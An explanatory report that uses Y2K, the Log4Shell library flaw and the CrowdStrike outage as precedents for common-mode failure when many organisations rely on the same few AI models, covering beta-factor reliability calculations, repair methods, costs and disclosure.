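# Y2K, Log4Shell and CrowdStrike as precedents for failures of shared AI models

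## Common-mode failure and shared AI models

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, arose because programmers in thousands of organisations had separately stored years as two digits, so a computer could mistake 2000 for 1900. In December 2021 security researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging library that developers had built into a lot of other software. Attackers could use the flaw to run commands on other people's machines. In July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its product. According to Schneier on Security's *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness*, the outage affected more than 8.5 million machines, led airlines to cancel nearly 7,000 flights, and took down emergency telephone systems, factories and courthouses.

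In each case, unrelated organisations shared a dependency. Many organisations of the same kinds now use AI systems built on a small number of models. What can we learn from the three software faults about relying on so few models?

A common-mode failure occurs when several systems fail in the same way because they share a component, a design choice or an assumption. Here, "shared component" means anything that many organisations rely on, whether code, a convention, a live service or an AI model. Reliability engineers more often use the term "common-cause failure", and for most purposes the two terms are interchangeable. *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, a 1989 manual from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines it as two or more components being in a failed state at the same time, or within a short interval, as a direct result of a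 shared cause. The manual excludes cascades by adding that the shared cause should not itself be the failure of another component.

In a cascade, one system's failure causes the next. Rausand's risk assessment lectures, *Common Cause Failures*, describe the usual mechanism: the first item to fail shifts its load to its neighbours, which fail under it and shift the load again. The blackout of August 2003 in the north-eastern United States and Ontario spread this way, as tripped power lines shifted their load to lines that were still working. Zio (2025) illustrates common-cause failure with the fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which burned cables belonging to several safety systems. Those systems failed because their cables ran through the same place, not because one system's failure caused another's.

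Cutting the links between systems can stop a cascade, but it does not prevent a common-mode failure. Two hospitals that have never exchanged data will still fail together if they run the same faulty software. Real events often involve both kinds of failure. The CrowdStrike crashes had a single cause, but the flight cancellations that followed left aircraft and crews in the wrong cities for their next departures, causing a cascade of further delays.

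Definitions of common-cause failure differ on whether to include the outage of a shared AI model. Suppose a company's servers go down and a thousand hospitals lose the AI model they use online. Under the nuclear commission's strict definition, the hospitals' own software has not failed. It is "functionally unavailable", meaning that it can run but lacks the input it needs, and analysts would normally represent its dependence on the servers explicitly instead of treating the event as common cause. Zio's list of common causes, however, includes the failure of shared hardware outside the systems. The wider definition seems better for this report, because the hospitals all lose the model for the same reason and no hospital's failure causes another's.

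Rausand splits the shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several did. His coupling factors include the same design, software, maintenance staff and procedures, and he says that looking for them means looking for similarities. For Y2K, the root cause was a date field that was too short, and the coupling factor was a habit that programmers shared, even if they shared no code. CrowdStrike's customers were coupled by the same software and by a delivery procedure that put the same update on every machine at once.

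A shared weakness does not necessarily cause failures everywhere at once. Rausand gives the example of rising humidity in a room of gas detectors. All the detectors become more likely to fail, but the failures may be far apart, which gives people time to act. The nuclear commission's manual describes a plant that services three pumps a month apart and tests each one a month after its service. If a technician makes a mistake on the first pump, the test will probably expose it before anyone repeats it on the third. The staggered schedule makes the mistake less likely to affect all three pumps, even though they are no less alike.

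### The average and the worst case

If 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of an outage on a given day, the expected number of outages that day is 10. This is the sum of the individual chances (1,000 × 0.01), so it is the same whatever the causes. But how the outages are spread across days depends on whether they share a cause.

If the causes are independent, the daily number of hospitals with an outage stays close to 10. It is between 4 and 16 on about 96 days in 100, and a day without any outage comes roughly once in sixty years. The chance of 50 or more outages on the same day is below one in 10¹⁹. Now suppose that all 1,000 hospitals depend on one component that has a 1% chance of failing each day. On average, every hospital stops on three or four days a year, and there are no outages on the other days. The mean is still 10 hospitals a day, but the standard deviation rises from about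 3 to about 100.

Hospital outages do more harm when they happen together than when they are spread over time. Ambulances can take patients to the next hospital, and technicians can go where the faults are, only while most hospitals are working, which is true when ten of the 1,000 are down but not when all of them are. If the damage from each outage did not depend on how many other hospitals had stopped, the two arrangements would do the same total harm over the years.

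The example assumes each hospital's chance of an outage stays the same, but sharing may well lower it, because a large provider can afford better engineers than a small hospital. If the shared component fails on one day in 500 instead of one in 100, the average number of hospitals down falls from 10 a day to 2, and a manager who looks only at her own hospital's record has good reason to prefer it. But when the shared component does fail, all 1,000 hospitals still stop together. Sharing can therefore be a sensible choice for each hospital and still add to a risk that can't be seen in any single hospital's records.

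### The beta-factor model

Most real systems lie between full independence and full sharing, and nuclear engineers needed a way to account for this partial dependence in their calculations. Their safety systems rely on redundancy, such as two pumps where one would do. Zio warns that an analyst who ignores dependent failures will grossly underestimate the risk. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992), most of the recent plant assessments had found that common-cause failures contributed significantly to the estimated frequency of damage to the reactor core.

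The beta-factor model was the first that engineers applied to the problem, and it needs only one extra number. Let *p* be the probability that a unit is out of action from any cause. A fraction β of that probability belongs to causes that strike every unit in the group, and the rest belongs to causes that strike one unit alone. A given unit therefore fails on its own with probability (1 − β)*p*, and all units fail together with probability β*p*. Two redundant units are both down if each has failed separately or if the shared cause has struck, which gives approximately:

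P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β)*p*)² + β*p*

With *p* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.009², or 0.000081, and the second is 0.001, for a total of about 0.0011. Assuming independence would give 0.01², or 0.0001, which is too low by a factor of about eleven. The one-tenth of failures that have a shared cause account for more than nine-tenths of the risk of losing both units.

A third unit hardly helps. If failures were independent, all three units would fail together with a probability of one in a million, but the model gives 0.009³ + 0.001, which is still about 0.001. The joint failure probability cannot fall below β*p*, however many identical units are added. Lowering β to 0.01 helps far more, since two units then fail together with a probability of about 0.0002. Rausand reports the β values that engineers obtain from a checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety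 systems. They range from 0.5% to 5% for units that process signals and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves, so the β of 0.1 in the example is at the top of the second range.

For the hospitals, a β of 0.1 keeps the average at 10 outages a day but stops all 1,000 hospitals on about one day in 1,000, or once in a little under three years. That figure is an illustration, not an estimate. The model assumes that either one unit fails or all of them do. According to the nuclear commission's manual, this is only slightly too pessimistic for groups of up to three or four redundant units but generally too pessimistic for larger groups. In practice, a fault in a component with a thousand users would stop some of them but not others.

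Rausand also criticizes the model for fixing the total failure rate. When an engineer removes a shared cause and lowers β, the calculated rate of independent failures rises, which is absurd. The remedy is to lower *p* as well, but analysts often forget to.

Estimating β is harder for software than for pumps and valves, where engineers can use records of past failures. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao et al., 2022) adapts the beta factor model to the software of digital control systems and notes how little data there is on software failures with a common cause. Two pumps of the same make wear at different rates, but two copies of a program will hit the same bug whenever they receive the same input under the same conditions. For such faults β is close to 1, and a second copy adds almost no protection. AI models that many organisations share have a shorter history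 than ordinary software, so it would be rash to put a number on β for them. The beta factor model's floor still applies, because adding more copies of the same AI model does not remove a cause of failure that they share.

### What organisations share when they share a model

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains once on broad data and others use or adapt for many tasks. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The same foundation model may draft discharge letters in a hospital, answer customers at a bank and write code at a software firm that supplies both.

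Organisations that use the same AI model may share servers. A hosted model runs on machines owned by its provider or a cloud company, and customers reach it over the internet. If the servers stop, every customer who depends on them loses the model, and if the provider replaces the model, every customer gets the replacement. A hospital can avoid depending on those servers by running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines, but it will still have the same weights as everyone else who downloaded them. An input that gets round the safeguards of one copy is likely to work on the others, and the developer cannot recall the copies to fix them.

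Many models are made by further training an earlier one. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B, which takes images as well as text, appears to build on the company's text-only Llama 3.1 70B. A descendant may keep some of its ancestor's faults and lose others, so it is hard for outsiders to judge which faults the two share. Shared training data is a looser link. Two developers who never exchange weights may train on much the same web pages, and their models may learn the same mistakes from them. Y2K is the closest precedent for this, since the affected programs shared a date convention but no code.

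*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) discusses the hypothesis that models with shared components are more likely to give correlated outputs, and reports measurements in which models agreed on wrong answers more often than expected by chance. It also mentions a public leaderboard that lists over 2,000 models, but that count is a poor measure of diversity because many of the models may be related.

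Engineers call a group of systems a monoculture when they are so alike that one fault can affect most of them. Systems that use AI models can be a monoculture at one level but not at another. If half of a country's hospitals use a model through one cloud company and half use the same model through another, an outage at either company cuts off only half of the hospitals, but a flaw in the model's weights reaches all of them.

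Under the IAEA's guidance, analysts can generally treat fully diverse components as not susceptible to common-cause failure, but they should take care with diverse components that contain identical parts. Two rival products for writing medical notes contain an identical part if both send their text to the same foundation model. A hospital that uses one and keeps the other as a fallback has less protection than the two brand names suggest.

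The effect of a model failure on a sector depends on which tasks cannot continue without the model, and figures for AI adoption by firms do not measure that. A survey that asks firms whether they use AI counts a hospital where a clerk polishes letters with a chatbot the same as a hospital whose emergency department sorts patients by a model's output. If the model is unavailable for a day, the clerk can write the letters unaided, but the emergency department may be in serious trouble unless its nurses still sort patients by hand often enough to be good at it. Measuring dependence would require finding out which model each product uses, which tasks stop without it and how soon the interruption causes harm. Some firms could not even identify the model, because it came inside software they bought.

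## Y2K: one date convention in separately written programs

Computer memory was expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so programmers saved space by storing years as two digits, such as 65 for 1965. In a file of a million customers with five dates each, leaving out the century saved ten million characters. According to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, programmers saw this as a short-term measure and expected new hardware and software to remove the problem in time.

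*The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a Commerce Department study, explains that developers kept building new applications by slightly modifying older ones. As a result, very few systems were free of code or records from the 1970s and 1980s. Programmers kept using two-digit years into the early 1990s, although memory had become far cheaper.

### How the fault worked

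A program that stored years as two digits calculated a customer's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. In 1999, it correctly gave the age of someone born in 1965 as 99 − 65 = 34. In 2000, it calculated 00 − 65 = −65 instead of 35. The program might then stop with an error, which would at least reveal the problem. But if it had no room to store a minus sign, it could record the age as 65 and treat a 35-year-old as old enough for a pension, and nobody would have an obvious reason to check.

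Comparisons between dates failed too. A program that sorted invoices by year put 00 before 99, so it treated the newest invoices as the oldest. A routine that deleted the oldest records to free space would have deleted the newest. A bank card valid until 2002 looked expired in 1999, because 02 is less than 99. These faults could appear years before 2000, as soon as a program had to handle a date in 2000 or later.

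Programs could also mishandle 29 February 2000. Years divisible by four are leap years, except that years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year, although 1900 was not. A program that took 00 to mean 1900 would skip the day, as would one whose programmer knew the 100-year exception but not the 400-year one. A programmer who knew only the four-year rule got 2000 right by chance.

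Many machines also contained embedded chips, small processors that time a pump or a traffic light by subtracting a start time from an end time. As Brown and Campbell point out, such a chip could go wrong if it was running when its clock passed from 99 to 00. If it started after midnight, both times fell in the same century and the subtraction could still work. Turning the machine off and on again often fixed the problem.

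Two banks could buy payroll programs from rival suppliers, and both programs could still calculate an age of −65 if they stored years as two digits. The effects could differ, since one program might crash where another printed a wrong date on a letter. Brown and Campbell thought this variety made it less likely that large numbers of applications would crash together.

### Widening, windowing and replacement

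The most thorough repair was to widen the date field. The New York Review of Books described the job as finding every two-digit year and inserting 19 or 20 before it. This was tedious because date fields could be hard to find. Programmers also had to convert the stored records and change every program that read them, because a program that still expected two digits would read the 19 in 1965 as the year.

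The railway company Union Pacific had 12 million lines of code in 7,000 programs written in COBOL, a language common in business. According to Brown and Campbell, it expected the conversion to take 200,000 working hours, or 100 people working for a year. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate committee's final report, mentions a widely used estimate of one dollar per line, which would put Union Pacific's cost at about $12 million.

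Correcting a date was usually cheap once someone had found it. Most of the money went to searching and testing, and some experts estimated that testing alone took up to half of the total. Some specialists found that 5 to 10% of the software that programmers had repaired and extensively checked was still defective. Repairs could also introduce new errors. The telephone company Ameritech updated its software for 2000 and ended up with so many mistakes in the government listings of the Milwaukee directory that it agreed to reprint them.

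Windowing was quicker because the programmer could leave the two-digit years in existing records unchanged and add a rule for guessing the century. With a pivot year of 20, the program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. In 2000, it correctly calculates the age of someone born in 65 as 2000 − 1965 = 35. But two digits can distinguish only a hundred years, so the same program reads the birth year of a woman born in 1915 as 2015 and calculates her age in 2000 as −15.

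The Senate committee also warned of problems when systems with different pivots exchange two-digit dates. A system with a pivot of 20 reads 35 as 1935, while one with a pivot of 50 reads it as 2035. Each program may pass its own tests, and the error appears only when they are connected.

The committee also expected trouble as the pivot year approached. On 1 January 2020, a program with a pivot of 20 reads the current year as 1920 and calculates the age of the person born in 1965 as −45, repeating the original fault twenty years later. Programs that handle future dates can fail sooner. A five-year bank card issued in 2016 expires in 21, which the program reads as 1921. Choosing a later pivot postpones the failure but causes the program to misread more old dates.

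January 2020 did bring date failures, though not all of them came from windowing. Splunk, which makes software for collecting and searching computer logs, warned customers that unpatched copies would stop recognising two-digit years on 1 January, because the software accepted them only up to 19. The company dates from 2003, so its developers had built this limit into a new product, though it resembled the limits left by Y2K repairs. New York parking meters began refusing cards at the same time. The supplier traced the fault to an end date in its payment software, though some people blamed Y2K.

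Replacing the whole system removed the old code and could bring lasting benefits, but it was expensive and had to be done by a deadline. The US Postal Service completely renovated its information systems. Lamonts Apparel, a chain of 38 department stores, spent $10 million on new registers and other hardware, then filed for bankruptcy protection, giving unexpected Y2K costs as one reason. Businesses that had equipment with embedded chips often had to either replace it or wait to see whether it failed. In one survey that Brown and Campbell cite, about 10% of businesses chose to wait.

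Some organisations set their clocks back. This kept a machine running, but according to the committee it postponed the permanent repair, and it was the most common fix outside the United States.

### What the work cost

The best-known estimates measure different things. The Senate committee collected most of them, and *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) gives the official figure for Australia.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
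|---|---|---|
| US Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| US Commerce Department | US government and business, 1995–2001 | about $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner Group | United States | $150–225 billion |
| International Data Corporation | World | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |
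| Australian government | Australian economy | A$12 billion |

The Commerce Department's $100 billion figure for Y2K costs includes federal spending and an allowance for breakdowns after the date change, according to Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999). The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Putting Y2K Behind It, Commerce Dept. Says* put the total for the same years at $114 billion, with a peak of $32 billion in 1998.

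None of these totals isolates the extra cost of the date fault. A firm that replaced its computers in 1998 instead of 2001 could count the whole purchase as Y2K spending, and Brown and Campbell acknowledge that some of the money went on investments that firms would have made later anyway. Quiggin suspects that the Australian figure is too high because the Commonwealth government's programme cost only A$544 million, although the government was a large part of the economy and more systematic about repairs than most.

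### Testing and disclosure

A firm that had repaired all its own programs could still receive bad data from a bank or supplier. It had few ways to check their software, and those companies had reason to keep quiet about faults that might lead to lawsuits. In October 1998 the US Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which limited companies' liability for good-faith statements about their readiness. The act also eased fears that sharing such information with competitors would break antitrust law. A second law, passed in July 1999, discouraged frivolous lawsuits and encouraged companies to fix problems before going to court.

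President Clinton created a council in February 1998 to coordinate the work. It set up more than 20 working groups, each chaired by a federal agency and including trade associations, through which firms could share what they had learned. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, published guides to assessment, testing and contingency planning. It also issued more than 160 reports and testimonies on readiness, according to its *Y2K Lessons Learned* (2000). Some agencies needed less prompting. The Social Security Administration had started work in 1989, and GAO's *Social Security Administration* (2000) records only minor problems there at the date change.

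Banks needed to test their connections as well as their own programs. A committee at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, coordinated tests across 34 payment systems and 500 financial institutions. Governments elsewhere started later. About 120 countries sent delegates to the United Nations' first Y2K meeting in December 1998, and the head of the US council thought half the delegates weren't sure why they had come. More than 170 countries attended the second meeting six months later, and by then nearly all had a serious national programme.

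### What failed in 2000

The Senate committee counted hundreds of reported problems but no serious disruption. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down after their date was set to 1 January 1900. A fault at a bank delayed $50 million in payments from Medicare, the public health insurance programme, by one day. Seven of the Navajo Nation police's eight dispatch servers failed, and officers worked by hand until technicians repaired the servers on 19 January. In England, a registry office's system put 1900 on birth certificates.

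The failure most clearly relevant to national security was in a US Defense Department satellite intelligence system. It happened at the ground station shortly after midnight Greenwich time, and the committee describes it as a degradation of the system. According to The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise*, the satellite was out of use for a few days.

The committee's list is incomplete and not fully reliable. The committee's staff could not verify every incident or confirm that Y2K had caused it, and organisations had no incentive to report faults they could quietly repair. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, declared no incidents on the official international website even though reliable news services had reported some in those countries.

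One of the worst documented failures was in a laboratory at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England. The laboratory used a program called Pathlan to estimate a pregnant woman's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome from her blood results, age, weight and length of pregnancy. According to The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error*, the hospital's acting chief executive said the age variable was causing the problem. No other British hospital used the program for this purpose, so no other laboratory was likely to find the fault first.

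The official inquiry found 150 wrong results. The Independent reported in *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* that the hospital had told these women, most of them over 35, that their risk was low when it was high. Four of them had babies with Down's syndrome and two decided on late abortions. The error went unnoticed for four months because the program kept running and its results looked normal.

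### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

Quiggin argues that most of the money was wasted, and his main example is Italy. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and confined repairs to critical systems, yet the country had no serious trouble. The Senate committee listed some failures there, including a court system in Bari that erased its data for 1999, but nothing like the collapse some English-speaking commentators had predicted. Small firms and schools in many countries also did little to prepare and had few problems.

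Quiggin thinks the evidence was decisive by mid-1999. Many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year, and the consultancy Gartner expected 35% of all failures to occur in 1999. No critical system had failed, so he inferred that none would fail in 2000 either. This argument is weaker than the one from Italy because it assumes that the early faults were representative of later ones. Brown and Campbell observed that errors before the date change often affected forecasting and scheduling, which an organisation can do without for a while.

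If the repairs were excessive, few officials objected. Quiggin argues that this was because a manager who approved needless work risked little, while one who refused it could face blame and a lawsuit after any breakdown. This is a plausible explanation of overspending, but it doesn't establish how much there was.

The Senate committee judged the spending necessary and gave several reasons why late starters had done well. They could use diagnostic tools and experience that early starters had already paid for. Multinational companies repaired their foreign plants and pressed host countries to prepare. Outsiders underestimated how much work countries did in the last two months of 1999, and many operators had extra staff on duty or switched to manual control. Quiggin replies that lessons from early starters could not have been enough if every device really needed a detailed check, and that if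 they were enough, Australia could have waited for them too.

His reply is a strong argument against checking fax machines and microwave ovens. It is weaker for packaged software, where one repair by the supplier serves every customer, at home or abroad. Also, not every country could have waited, because somebody had to develop the tools and find the faults.

Some of the best evidence comes from customers who had not installed a supplier's upgrade. A small trucking firm in Portland could not open its accounts. Merchants with an old version of CyberCash's payment software charged customers twice. In Kazakhstan, air conditioning and lifts failed in government buildings. In these cases the fault was real and the upgrade would presumably have prevented it. But the owners could repair most of the damage afterwards, and Quiggin's preferred policy of "fix on failure" relies on such repairs being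 possible.

The committee's own figures support the sceptics on embedded chips. In late 1998 analysts projected that 2 to 3% of the chips would fail, but tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. The figures for ordinary business software are harder to interpret. The committee lists malfunctions at more than 15% of small businesses in France and computer failures at about 5% of private firms in Britain. France had no campaign on the American or British scale, so the comparison favours the defenders, but the two figures cover different kinds of firm and perhaps different kinds of fault.

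The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Quiggin wanted vigorous repairs to critical systems that must run continuously, and objected to treating everything else the same way. He was probably right about most small firms. But "fix on failure" requires somebody to notice the failure while it can still be corrected. A shop notices at once when its till stops, but the Sheffield laboratory went on issuing wrong results for four months.

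The number of organisations that need help at the same time also matters. One firm can fix a payroll program after it breaks if programmers are available, but in January 2000 thousands of firms might have needed the same programmers. Brown and Campbell expected shortages of patches and replacement parts even after years of preparation. The few organisations that waited may have fared well because many others had made their repairs early.

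Records from the repair projects could have settled much of this. For each fault that testers found, an evaluator would need to know what the fault would have done in normal use, how soon anyone would have noticed and how long the repair would have taken. Engineers could also have run unrepaired copies of important systems with the clock set to 2000. Researchers could have surveyed similar firms that used the same software but prepared to different degrees, promising confidentiality so that the firms would admit their failures.

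Neither the Australian nor the American government carried out a study of this kind. In *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the event, Quiggin observes that hardly anyone has changed their mind. One reader who had worked on laboratory software in the late 1990s replied, recalling faults that would have affected a company serving millions of patients in Queensland. Quiggin answered that this supported his point, since he had never disputed the value of repairs in large organisations whose critical systems depended on correct dates.

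## Log4Shell: a flaw in a library built into other software

Programmers rarely write a whole program themselves. For common tasks they use libraries, ready-made code that they build into their own programs. A logging library records what a program does. For example, when someone fails to log in to a bank's website, the program sends the library a line of text, and the library adds the time and writes the line to a file. Technicians read the file when something breaks, and security staff search it for signs of intruders.

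Log4j is a logging library for programs written in Java, a language common in business software. It dates from 1999, and volunteers maintain it under the non-profit Apache Software Foundation. It is free and works well, so developers have built it into thousands of other software packages. Organisations had years to prepare for Y2K, but most learned of the Log4j flaw at about the same time as the attackers.

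### How a line of text could run an attacker's code

Log entries often contain text from outside the program. If a visitor to the bank's website types a wrong username, the program may log the name exactly as typed. Logging it should be harmless, since the library only has to copy the text.

Version 2 of Log4j let developers put placeholders in messages. Log4j would look up the value a placeholder stood for, such as the name of the machine, and write that instead. It searched the whole message for placeholders, including any part that a stranger had typed. One kind of placeholder used the Java Naming and Directory Interface (JNDI), which lets a Java program request data from a directory on another computer. Log4j did not check whether the program's owner trusted that computer.

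An attacker could therefore type a placeholder naming his own server into the username box. The login failed, and the bank's program logged the name. Log4j treated the placeholder as an instruction and contacted the attacker's server, whose reply directed the program to some code. The program loaded and ran the code, which could give the attacker control of the bank's machine.

The attacker needed no password, and nobody at the bank had to click on anything. For these reasons, analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database gave the flaw a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible. The bank's own programmers might have contributed only by logging what a visitor typed, which is normal practice.

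### From the first report to the last fix

The dates below come from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The board was a US government panel of officials and private-sector experts set up to study major cyber incidents, and this was its first review.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July 2013 | The Log4j team accepts an outside contributor's code for JNDI lookups |
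| 24 November 2021 | A security engineer at Alibaba Cloud in China reports the flaw to Apache by email |
| 29 November | Apache's developers start reviewing a fix on a public website |
| 6 December | Apache marks a repaired version as a candidate for release, without a security warning |
| 9 December | A Chinese security company, BoundaryX, discusses the flaw on the messaging service WeChat, and Twitter users report attacks |
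| 10 December | Apache releases the fix as version 2.15.0 |
| 14 December | Apache discloses a second flaw that lets attackers run code; version 2.16.0 fixes it |
| 18 December | Apache discloses a flaw that lets attackers stop a program from working; version 2.17.0 fixes it |
| 28 December | Apache discloses a flaw open to attackers who can already edit Log4j's settings; version 2.17.1 fixes it |

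The flaw was in Log4j for more than eight years before anyone reported it. The board concluded that a reviewer who understood the security risks of JNDI could have caught it in 2013, but the volunteers had no money for such a review. Apache's developers told the board that automated security tests would have missed it.

Apache had the fix ready for review within days, but anyone could see the work in progress. BoundaryX's post analysed the candidate version of 6 December, so the company may have discovered the flaw by reading the fix. The board thought this explanation reasonable but could not verify it. Apache had decided that keeping the flaw secret was impractical because so many people used Log4j. The board advised open-source projects to assume that a publicly visible fix reveals the flaw, and to publish the warning at the same time.

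Attackers seem to have had little or no head start. One company saw someone using the flaw over two days from 1 December, but the activity looked like a test of the Alibaba engineer's demonstration. The board, which also examined classified information, found no other confirmed use before 9 December.

Alibaba told China's industry ministry about the flaw on 13 December, 19 days after it told Apache. Chinese rules require companies to report flaws in their own products to the ministry within two days, and news outlets reported that the ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba as a punishment. The board could not confirm the reason for the suspension. It worried that such penalties would discourage researchers from reporting flaws to a library's maintainers first, and that early reports would let the Chinese government exploit flaws before a fix existed. Log4j is so widely used that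 anyone who learns of a flaw in it early could use it to break into a great many organisations.

### Indirect dependencies

Many organisations that used Log4j had never chosen it. Suppose a company sells an appointment system to hospitals. Its developers use a package that prints letters to patients. The letter package uses another package to read templates, and the template package uses Log4j to record errors:

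appointment system → letter package → template package → Log4j

Log4j is an indirect dependency of the appointment system, meaning that the system uses it only because another of its components does. Log4j is three levels down, and the developers chose only the letter package, so they won't find Log4j by searching their own code.

A repair normally has to move up the chain one step at a time. The maintainers of the template package release a version that uses the repaired Log4j, the maintainers of the letter package adopt that version, the company updates the appointment system, and the hospitals install the update. If each step takes a week, the hospitals are safe four weeks after Apache's fix. If the maintainers of the letter package have lost interest in it, the repair may never reach the hospitals.

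The appointment system's developers could take a shortcut by specifying the repaired Log4j at the top of the chain, which would override the old version. According to Google, whose researchers studied the problem in December 2021, Java developers usually specify an exact version of each component. The tool that assembles the program uses that version unless a different one appears earlier in the chain. But the developers would first have to know that Log4j was there, and a hospital that had bought the finished program could not make the change itself.

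JavaScript developers more often accept any version within a range, so their tools install a fix the next time they build the program. Google points out that the tools may also install new faults this way.

On 16 December, Google researchers counted 35,863 packages in Maven Central, the main public store of Java packages, that had at least one version dependent on the affected Log4j code. That was over 8% of the store. The average security warning about a package in the store applies to 2% of packages, and the median applies to less than 0.1%.

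This first count was too high. The official notice of the flaw had listed two parts of Log4j, log4j-core and log4j-api, but a later version made clear that only log4j-core had the flaw. When Google counted only packages that depended on log4j-core, it got just over 17,000, roughly 4% of the store and still twice the average.

Google's figures for how deep Log4j sat in the chain of dependencies come from the uncorrected count of 35,863 packages. About 7,000 of those packages used Log4j directly. In more than 80% of the 35,863, it was more than one level down, most often five levels and in some cases nine. The proportions for log4j-core alone may differ, but the depth helps to explain why so many organisations had trouble finding it.

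In less than a week, maintainers had fixed 4,620 packages, or 13% of those then counted as affected. Three days later, on 19 December, the share was 25%, but it rose partly because the count no longer included packages that never had the flaw. Google also found that maintainers had fixed only 48% of the packages affected by earlier critical flaws in Java packages.

These figures count packages, not machines at risk. One package may run on a million servers and another on none. The survey also missed software that companies distribute themselves, which would include the hospital's appointment system.

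### Finding every copy

Apache could not notify Log4j's users individually because, like most open-source projects, it kept no list of them. Nobody had a full list of the products that contained Log4j either, so organisations had to search their own machines and ask every supplier. Common scanning tools often missed copies inside other components.

One US cabinet department told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks from the flaw, or about a year's work for 16 people. Such efforts delayed other work, including fixing other security flaws. The three later fixes added to the work, because a team that had installed version 2.15.0 on the first weekend had to decide each time whether to start again.

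Where technicians could not upgrade Log4j, they tried to stop the attack at one of its steps. Some filtered out incoming traffic that contained suspicious placeholders, though attackers soon learned to disguise them. Others blocked outgoing connections from their servers so that Log4j could not reach the attacker's machine, or deleted the file within Log4j that performed the lookup. A few took systems off the network. These measures gave temporary protection but left the old version in place.

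The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the US government's work on civilian computer security, set up a public list of vulnerable products that outside researchers added to. On 17 December, CISA gave civilian federal agencies two weeks to deal with the flaw. In January, the Federal Trade Commission warned companies that it could take legal action if they failed to protect consumers' data. The board heard anecdotal reports that this warning prompted a lot of repair work.

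Some organisations already had software bills of materials, which list the components inside a program, including those that other components rely on. With a complete set of these lists, a hospital could look up Log4j and see every affected product in minutes. But when the board spoke to groups representing organisations that used such lists, none reported having found Log4j with them. The lists described components in different ways and often omitted the version number, so software could not search them reliably.

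Organisations had to make a similar search in November 2026, when the security company Calif disclosed a flaw in Java itself, soon known as Java4Shell. *CISA warns of 'Java4Shell,' an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA told organisations to check their software inventories for affected copies of Java, including copies inside other companies' applications. Calif said that one of its researchers, using AI, found the flaw in an hour and had a working attack two hours later, at a cost of less than $200. If other researchers and attackers can do the same, organisations will have to search much more often, and those without good inventories will struggle to keep up.

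### Fewer attacks than experts predicted

Attackers used Log4Shell. One security company told the board it had investigated several ransomware attacks that used the flaw between January and March 2022. In these attacks, criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Check Point researchers saw state-backed hackers using the flaw, and Sophos researchers saw a wave of attacks on servers running VMware Horizon, which gives staff remote access to their desktops. Attacks in December alone put the flaw on CISA's list of the most routinely exploited vulnerabilities of 2021.

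Yet when the board finished its review in July 2022, it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that had used Log4j. It also found that, "somewhat surprisingly", there had been less exploitation than many experts predicted.

Five days after the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit the flaw. That figure does not measure the damage attackers did, because an attempt may fail and many came from researchers looking for vulnerable machines. A security company told the board that known researchers and security firms were behind much of the early activity. Akamai, another internet company, traced about 57% of the activity it saw in the first week to known malicious actors.

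Fast defence is one possible reason for the low number of serious attacks. Thousands of specialists worked through the weekend after the disclosure and through the holidays. Israel's cyber agency saw about 3 million attempts and credited its quick recovery to having assigned staff to critical infrastructure in advance. But the board found that many organisations had not finished patching seven months later, and fast defence cannot explain why attackers left those organisations alone. It probably explains the lack of attacks on critical infrastructure better than the low number overall, because defenders had good reason to fix the most important systems first.

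Differences between products may also have helped, although the board did not suggest this. The faulty code was the same everywhere, but products differed in what they logged, which version of Java they ran and whether they could connect to the internet. Attackers who got into one product also had to work out what they could reach from it. The wave of attacks on VMware Horizon fits this explanation, since criminals with a reliable method for one product will look for more copies of it. Those attacks may also stand out only because investigators were looking there.

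The nearest expert statement on this point concerns Java4Shell. In the Financial Express' *What is Java4Shell, and how can companies protect themselves*, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys said that attackers would need a different sequence of steps for each product, which slows mass exploitation but does not protect an organisation that an attacker has specifically targeted. Two days after the patch, exploitation attempts had begun, but nobody had confirmed a successful attack (Kovacs, *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories*, 2026). At the end of November, the security vendor CrowdSec still saw no mass exploitation (*Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)*, 2026).

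This is only weak evidence about Log4Shell, which was far easier to exploit than Java4Shell. Java4Shell corrupts a program's memory, affects only some versions of Java on certain Intel and AMD processors, and an attack on it can fail because of network conditions. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, called exploiting Log4Shell "unbelievably simple", so differences between products must have been a smaller obstacle.

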